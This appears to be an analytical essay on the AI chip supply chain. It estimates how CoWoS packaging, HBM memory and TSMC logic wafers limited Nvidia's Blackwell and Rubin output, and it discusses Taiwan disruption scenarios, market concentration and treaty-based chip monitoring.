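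The first servers were delayed less than The Information's report had implied. Culpium wrote that the 72-GPU version, originally due in early November, would ship around the first week of December. Nvidia later reported about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, well above the "several billion" it had forecast in August.

### Estimating which component ran short

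By then TSMC's packaging lines were nearly full. The most detailed public estimates come from a dataset Epoch AI launched in May 2026. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from 2024 through 2025.

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each company sold, largely from revenue, and adds chips the companies had built but not sold. It counts each component at the time the factories used it, which is about ten weeks before sale for processor wafers and eight weeks for packaging and memory. It then uses die sizes, yields and memory capacities to convert the chip counts into numbers of wafers and the dollar value of the memory. To estimate supply, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed wafer price, draws a straight line between year-end reports of CoWoS capacity, and infers the size of the HBM market from memory makers' disclosures. Almost all of these inputs are uncertain,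 so it runs the calculation 10,000 times with values from plausible ranges and gives a 90% interval around each result.

| | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | All four designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | about 87% |
| HBM, by value | 45.6% | 69.3% | about 90% |
| Advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm) | 5.4% | 7.4% | about 10% |

These are the central estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* as of late November 2026. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which assumes a longer gap between wafer and sale, estimates the four companies' share at over 90% of CoWoS and about 12% of logic. The components rank in the same order in both.

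The pressure on packaging eased during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83–86% over the next three quarters, as TSMC raised capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later.

Blackwell production was tighter than those averages imply, because some of the spare capacity was the wrong kind. TSMC had built mostly CoWoS-S lines, and Patel and colleagues describe it converting some of them to CoWoS-L while it prepared a new plant. Conversion takes lines out of use temporarily, which makes output uneven. Huang described the change as "increasing capacity into CoWoS-L" in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. Nvidia had reportedly secured more than 70% of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity for 2025, according to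 TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sees CoWoS Order Surge* (2025).

Some of the scarce packaging went into chips that Nvidia could not sell. Epoch AI estimates that US export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, slower chips from the H100's generation made for the Chinese market. Nvidia had completed most of them since January. If each wafer yielded 27 packages, as estimated for the H100, 650,000 H20s would have used about 25,000 CoWoS wafers, well over half of TSMC's monthly capacity at the time.

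Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. The bank JP Morgan, for instance, put Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. Other checks are weaker evidence because the trade site SemiWiki supplied both some of the model's capacity figures and some of the shares used to test it. Epoch AI considers its annual totals more reliable than its quarterly ones.

### What 100,000 Blackwell GPUs require

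Epoch AI models the B200 as two dies of about 800 square millimetres. It puts the yield of good dies at 40–70%, most likely 60%, and the share of packages that pass testing at 65–95%. By the geometric estimate used for the H100, 61 such dies fit on a wafer. With a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of Epoch AI's range, 100,000 working GPUs need

$$\frac{100{,}000}{(61/2) \times 0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 6{,}800 \text{ logic wafers.}$$

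The packaging yield belongs in this sum because a failed package takes two good dies with it.

For packaging, the main question is how many wiring layers fit on a CoWoS wafer. A square of 2,570 square millimetres measures just under 51 mm on each side, and a four-by-four grid of these barely fits inside the usable circle. Real layers need gaps between the parts, so 15 per wafer is a reasonable assumption. The requirement is then

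$$\frac{100{,}000}{15 \times 0.8} \approx 8{,}300 \text{ CoWoS wafers.}$$

Epoch AI's cost figures also imply about 15 packages per wafer, but that count may already exclude failed packages. If it does, the requirement falls to about 6,700 CoWoS wafers.

| | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for 100,000 B200s | 6,800 | 8,300 |
| TSMC's monthly supply, early 2025 | 147,000 (5 nm family) | 39,000 |
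| Share of a month's supply | 5% | 21% |
| TSMC's monthly supply, late 2025 | 192,000 (5 nm family) | 66,000 |
| Share of a month's supply | 4% | 13% |

Nvidia and TSMC were aiming to make a million Blackwell GPUs a quarter. At that rate, Blackwell would have taken about 15% of TSMC's 5 nm output in early 2025 but 71% of its CoWoS capacity. Most of that capacity had not yet been converted to CoWoS-L, and other AI chips needed packaging too. TSMC's logic lines were also busy, but mostly with orders for phone, PC and networking chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that AI companies could outbid those customers for logic wafers. In packaging, AI companies competed almost entirely with one another, so more output had to come from new lines or better yields. Raising the packaging yield from 65% to 95% would produce 46% more GPUs from the same lines,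 which is why the early defects mattered so much.

In February 2025 Morgan Stanley projected that Nvidia would need 535,000 wafers for AI processors that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*. That is much higher than the roughly 283,000 wafers implied by Epoch AI's share for 2025, and the published chart does not explain the gap. Even 535,000 wafers would have been about 14% of the world's advanced logic supply by Epoch AI's count.

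### Memory becomes the tighter limit

As packaging capacity grew, Nvidia was putting more memory into each GPU. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the HBM in a B200 costs $2,900, compared with $1,100 for packaging and $900 for the two processor dies. Failed packages add about $1,000, mostly for the memory and dies lost with them. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, and Epoch AI estimates that it made up 63% of the GPUs Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025.

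Epoch AI assumes that HBM3E costs $15 per gigabyte. At that price, and with the same 80% packaging yield, 100,000 B200s need about $360 million of memory. In early 2025 that was about 17% of a month's global HBM supply, compared with 21% of CoWoS. By the end of the year, 100,000 B300s needed about $540 million of memory, which was 14% of a much larger monthly supply, compared with 13% of CoWoS. The chips were now taking a larger share of memory than of packaging, though the difference is small and depends on the assumed price.

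Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world market roughly doubled to $35 billion. Part of the extra supply became available because Chinese companies lost access to HBM. They had stockpiled it before US export controls took effect in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated seven million stacks that month, but their purchases then fell sharply. The four US designers, which had used about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024, took 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth.

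The last figure probably overstates how much memory went into chips that quarter. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the GPU-related raw materials Nvidia held in January 2026, and that Nvidia had bought 70% of that HBM in the final quarter of 2025. On those assumptions, about $1 billion of memory, or 9% of the quarter's supply, was bought for stock. But stockpiling is also consistent with a real shortage, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold their whole output for the year.

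TrendForce's *Global AI Server & Supply Chain Outlook 2026* (2026) listed both CoWoS packaging and HBM memory as still tight in May. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported that some customers were offering twice the regular price to secure components. Nvidia was still increasing Blackwell production and, according to TrendForce, had reportedly shifted more of its wafer orders to it by April. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

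## What the dependence means for the supply of frontier training compute (late 2026)

By late October 2026 Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a total of $540 billion, which also includes commitments to customers. The supply commitments had grown almost eightfold in a year, from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and then to the October 2026 figure.

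Nvidia's $390 billion in purchase commitments covers memory makers, packagers and other suppliers as well as TSMC. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would pay for more than three years of production, so they make sense only if sales keep growing fast. If a tenth of the purchases proved useless, Nvidia would lose $39 billion, about 60% of the quarter's net income.

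For now, supply was limiting Nvidia's growth more than demand was, according to the company. In August it forecast 70% revenue growth for the following year. Huang told analysts that demand was growing much faster but that supply allowed only 70%, and said of the suppliers that "everybody is really running flat out" (Fortune (2026)). As Nvidia's chief executive, Huang has good reason to describe demand as strong, but TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, gave a similar account in July, calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

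### TSMC's plans

In 2023 TSMC worried about a "short-term frenzy" and held its capital spending near $32 billion. On its October 2026 earnings call, it confirmed a budget of $60–64 billion for the year and expected revenue to grow by about 44%. *台积电法说会* ("TSMC's earnings call"), by 张, is a Chinese transcript of the call, on which Wei said that TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction. He said it would build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. TSMC had also sent staff to check whether American data centers were being built on time and had enough electricity, a direct test of whether customers' orders are real.

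TSMC did not say how much CoWoS capacity it would have in 2027. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of that capacity to fall as AMD uses more. Nvidia could still get more chips if total capacity grows enough. For example, if capacity grew by half while Nvidia's share fell from 60% to 50%, Nvidia would get 25% more wafers.

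Larger packages will use up some of the new capacity. Wei said TSMC was already mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and developing ones nine and 14 times the limit. A square package five times the limit measures about 65 mm on each side. Only 12 fit on a round wafer, even without gaps, compared with about 15 Blackwell packages. TSMC is therefore also working on CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel.

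### Rubin and the move to 3 nm

Blackwell's successor, Rubin, entered full production in May 2026 and brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments. Like Blackwell, it joins two dies near the reticle limit, but TSMC makes them on a 3 nm process. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, two and a half times its figure for Blackwell, so each wafer yields far more computing power. Nvidia also sells Rubin with its own central processor, Vera, and said in November that the Vera Rubin systems use TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes and CoWoS.

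Rubin may need about 23% of TSMC's 3 nm output, by a rough estimate. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, and 3 nm made up 33% of its wafer revenue. If wafers made up about 87% of total revenue and a 3 nm wafer cost $22,000, TSMC shipped about 200,000 of them a month. Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, which would mean about two million GPUs at $50,000 each, including the networking and other equipment sold with them. With the die count and yields used earlier for Blackwell, two million Rubins a quarter would take about 45,000 wafers a month. The share would be higher if yields on the newer process were lower, and Vera needs wafers too.

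By the same method, two million Blackwells a quarter would have taken about 24% of TSMC's 5 nm output in late 2025, so a share as large as Rubin's is not new. But the competition for wafers has changed. When Nvidia increased H100 production, TSMC's 5 nm lines were partly idle and phone makers were moving their best chips to newer processes. At 3 nm, Nvidia competes with Apple and with other designers of AI chips. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) reported that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all short and that Nvidia and Apple dominated it. Nvidia can outbid a maker of cheap phones fairly easily, but Amazon and Google can also pay the wafer prices that AI chips support.

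Wafer capacity also takes longer to add than packaging capacity. TSMC usually stops expanding a process once it reaches its target, but Wei said it was making an exception for 3 nm. The company expects new 3 nm factories to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter, and in both Japan and Tainan in 2028. In the meantime it is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which takes some capacity away from older chips. Apple's move to 2 nm should free some wafers. Even so, logic wafers could plausibly limit Nvidia's output in 2027, alongside packaging and memory, though they did not in 2023 or 2025.

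### Huang's resignation and return

Huang's personal ties to TSMC have long seemed to help Nvidia get priority there, and in November 2026 he briefly left Nvidia. Its directors accepted his resignation on the 11th and made Colette Kress, the finance chief, interim chief executive. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA CEO Exit Puts Asian Chip Supplier Capacity in Focus* (2026) reported opposing views of the effect on supply. An unnamed executive at a Taiwanese supplier, speaking to Reuters before the announcement, feared that a successor would be less assertive in securing capacity, which might slow the supplier's expansion. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expected little effect on TSMC or other suppliers because Nvidia's business was strong.

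*Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that on 17 November, with Huang gone, Nvidia announced new supply agreements and forecast sales above Wall Street's expectations. *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the company also ruled out his return. The board reinstated him six days later.

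Huang's absence lasted only 12 days, which was too short to settle the disagreement. Wafers begun just before he left were still in the factory when he returned, and Nvidia must have largely negotiated the new agreements before he left. Fedasiuk's view is convincing for orders already placed, which rest on contracts and prepayments, but the supplier was worried about the next round of expansion, when someone at Nvidia must persuade other companies to build for demand that doesn't exist yet. Huang's reputation probably helps with that, though Nvidia increasingly pays for the expansion itself, which a successor could also do.

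### Ways out

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium. A lab that trains on them depends less on Nvidia but just as much on TSMC, which also makes these chips. They need the same advanced packaging and HBM as Nvidia's. Chen reported that Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, was getting more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity, so more Trainium chips may mean fewer wafers for TSMC's other customers.

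Samsung, Nvidia's other foundry, could make future AI processors but could not quickly take over Rubin. Engineers fit a chip's layout to one foundry's process, so moving the chip to another foundry means redoing much of the physical design, making new masks and raising the yield from scratch. That would probably take more than a year.

Intel offers a packaging technique called EMIB, which places small silicon bridges in the base under the dies, much as CoWoS-L places them in its wiring layer. It could relieve the packaging shortage, though the dies would still come from TSMC. TSMC does not seem worried about losing customers. Wei said in October that the company had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a factory Elon Musk plans to build, on condition that TSMC ran it. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*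 (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who saw the company asserting its bargaining power more openly.

Nvidia has put most of its effort into widening its choice of packagers. Its July and October 2026 agreements, worth nearly $3 billion, support new Amkor capacity in Arizona and South Korea, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026). Nvidia is also putting several billion dollars into lines at SPIL, a Taiwanese packager, that will expand Nvidia's reserved capacity by mid-2029. SPIL will make the silicon wiring layers as well as assemble and test the packages, which reduces Nvidia's dependence on TSMC but not on Taiwan. Other deals cover testing and substrates, the bases on which packages sit. Supply from the October agreements will arrive from 2027 through 2028, according to Uko's *Nvidia is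 bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026).

### Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona factory uses the 5 nm family, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. When TSMC announced the plant in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. A quarter of that would provide enough dies for about 74,000 B200s a month, at the yields assumed earlier.

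Packaging those dies into GPUs in the United States is harder than making them there. Judging by public announcements, TSMC has no CoWoS line in the country, although it plans two packaging plants in Arizona. Amkor said in 2025 that its new Arizona campus would begin production in early 2028. Nvidia's $1.5 billion prepayment for that expansion dates only from July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but Nvidia has not announced that it uses them for its AI processors. The United States can therefore probably package almost no Nvidia AI accelerators today, and Arizona's dies must go abroad, mostly to Taiwan.

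TSMC cannot make Rubin's dies in Arizona either until its second factory there starts 3 nm production in 2027. It is considering further sites in the United States, including Texas. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years, up from nearly two in 2026. That would be about $1.6–2.1 billion a quarter, based on the $53.3 billion of revenue it forecast for the fourth quarter. Nvidia and its customers could afford to cover this.

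### If production in Taiwan stopped

An earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop TSMC's output in Taiwan. GPUs already in data centers would keep running, so the first effect would be on growth. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power had been doubling about every seven months. If the stock doubles every $T$ months and nothing is added for $h$ months, then at the end of the halt it stands at this fraction of its trend:

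$$\frac{S_{\text{halt}}}{S_{\text{trend}}} = 2^{-h/T}$$

The table also shows a doubling time of ten months, which was Epoch AI's estimate in 2025 for Nvidia's chips alone.

| Length of halt | Stock relative to trend, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 81% |
| 7 months | 50% | 62% |
| 12 months | 30% | 44% |
| 24 months | 9% | 19% |

The calculation assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at the same rate, that no installed chips fail, and that factories elsewhere add nothing. The last assumption is too pessimistic, since factories in Arizona and China would keep producing. Given the shortages, growth in 2027 may also be slower than assumed.

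Deliveries would also stop and resume later than production. At first, GPUs that had already left Taiwan would continue to reach data centers. After the restart, new wafers would need three to four months in the factory and another one or two in packaging and testing. If a one-month stoppage ruined every wafer in process, no new GPUs would arrive for about five to seven months. Damage to the buildings or machines could extend the gap to years, because suppliers of chipmaking equipment already have little spare capacity.

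AI labs could protect their largest training runs for a while. A lab that used a quarter of its computing power for its biggest run could quadruple the computing power for that run by taking capacity from research and paying customers. Rental prices for existing GPUs would presumably rise sharply, benefiting whoever already owned the most.

### Concentration as a weakness

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, HBM 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100, which is the amount a company with a 90% share alone contributes to the index.

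Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing such an input altogether, because a higher price would hardly matter. Nvidia's costs support this. Epoch AI estimated that packaging a B200 costs about $1,100, so doubling that would add little to the cost of a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but the GPU can't be made without packaging.

A high score does not measure how likely an interruption is, and TSMC may hold its share because it is better at the work than anyone else. The index also counts companies rather than places, so the score would not change if TSMC moved half its packaging to Arizona, even though an earthquake in Taiwan would then do much less harm. Even if TSMC spread out its plants, the industry would still depend on one maker of the most advanced lithography machines and three makers of HBM.

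SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei-designed AI processors on the mainland, using older and less efficient processes. A halt to TSMC's production in Taiwan would therefore slow AI development worldwide but not stop it. It would hit American labs harder than Chinese labs that use domestic chips, and could narrow the American lead in computing power. This strengthens the case for building chip factories in the United States.

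### Concentration as a means of control

The same concentration could help governments limit AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in monitored facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because so few companies can make them.

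The limit of 16 is very low because 1,000 GPUs are enough to complete a training run of $10^{24}$ operations quickly. If an H100 sustains 40% of its peak of about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second, the run takes about 29,000 GPU-days, which is five years on 16 H100s or about a month on 1,000. Inspectors therefore could not let even 1,000 of the millions of GPUs that Nvidia sells each quarter go untracked.

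Counting at the packaging plant would help if inspectors also counted the failures. At a packaging yield of 80%, TSMC has to start 125,000 packages to get 100,000 working GPUs. Unless someone checked that the other 25,000 were defective and had been destroyed, a plant could hide 1,000 good ones among them.

Tracking new chips would not cover those already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would have to find these too, even if new production soon dwarfs the old stock as some people predict, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. At a doubling time of seven months, today's chips would make up only a quarter of the total after 14 months. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. This would make ever smaller groups of chips worth monitoring, which is one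 reason they also want to restrict research.

They also warn that the bottlenecks may loosen with time. Nvidia's deals with Amkor and SPIL loosen the one in packaging. Each new packaging site makes the supply of GPUs more secure but gives inspectors another place to watch. Inspectors could still manage about a dozen sites, and two plants on different continents are no harder to inspect than two in Taiwan if their governments cooperate.

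China's own factories pose a more serious problem, because monitoring TSMC does not show what SMIC makes. TSMC has also not always known where its own chips end up. In October 2024, according to Reuters, it stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would cover SMIC, since China would be one of its two leaders, but inspections would need Beijing's consent. If China did not join, the United States and its allies could still use TSMC's position to restrict what Chinese companies buy abroad, though each restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply.
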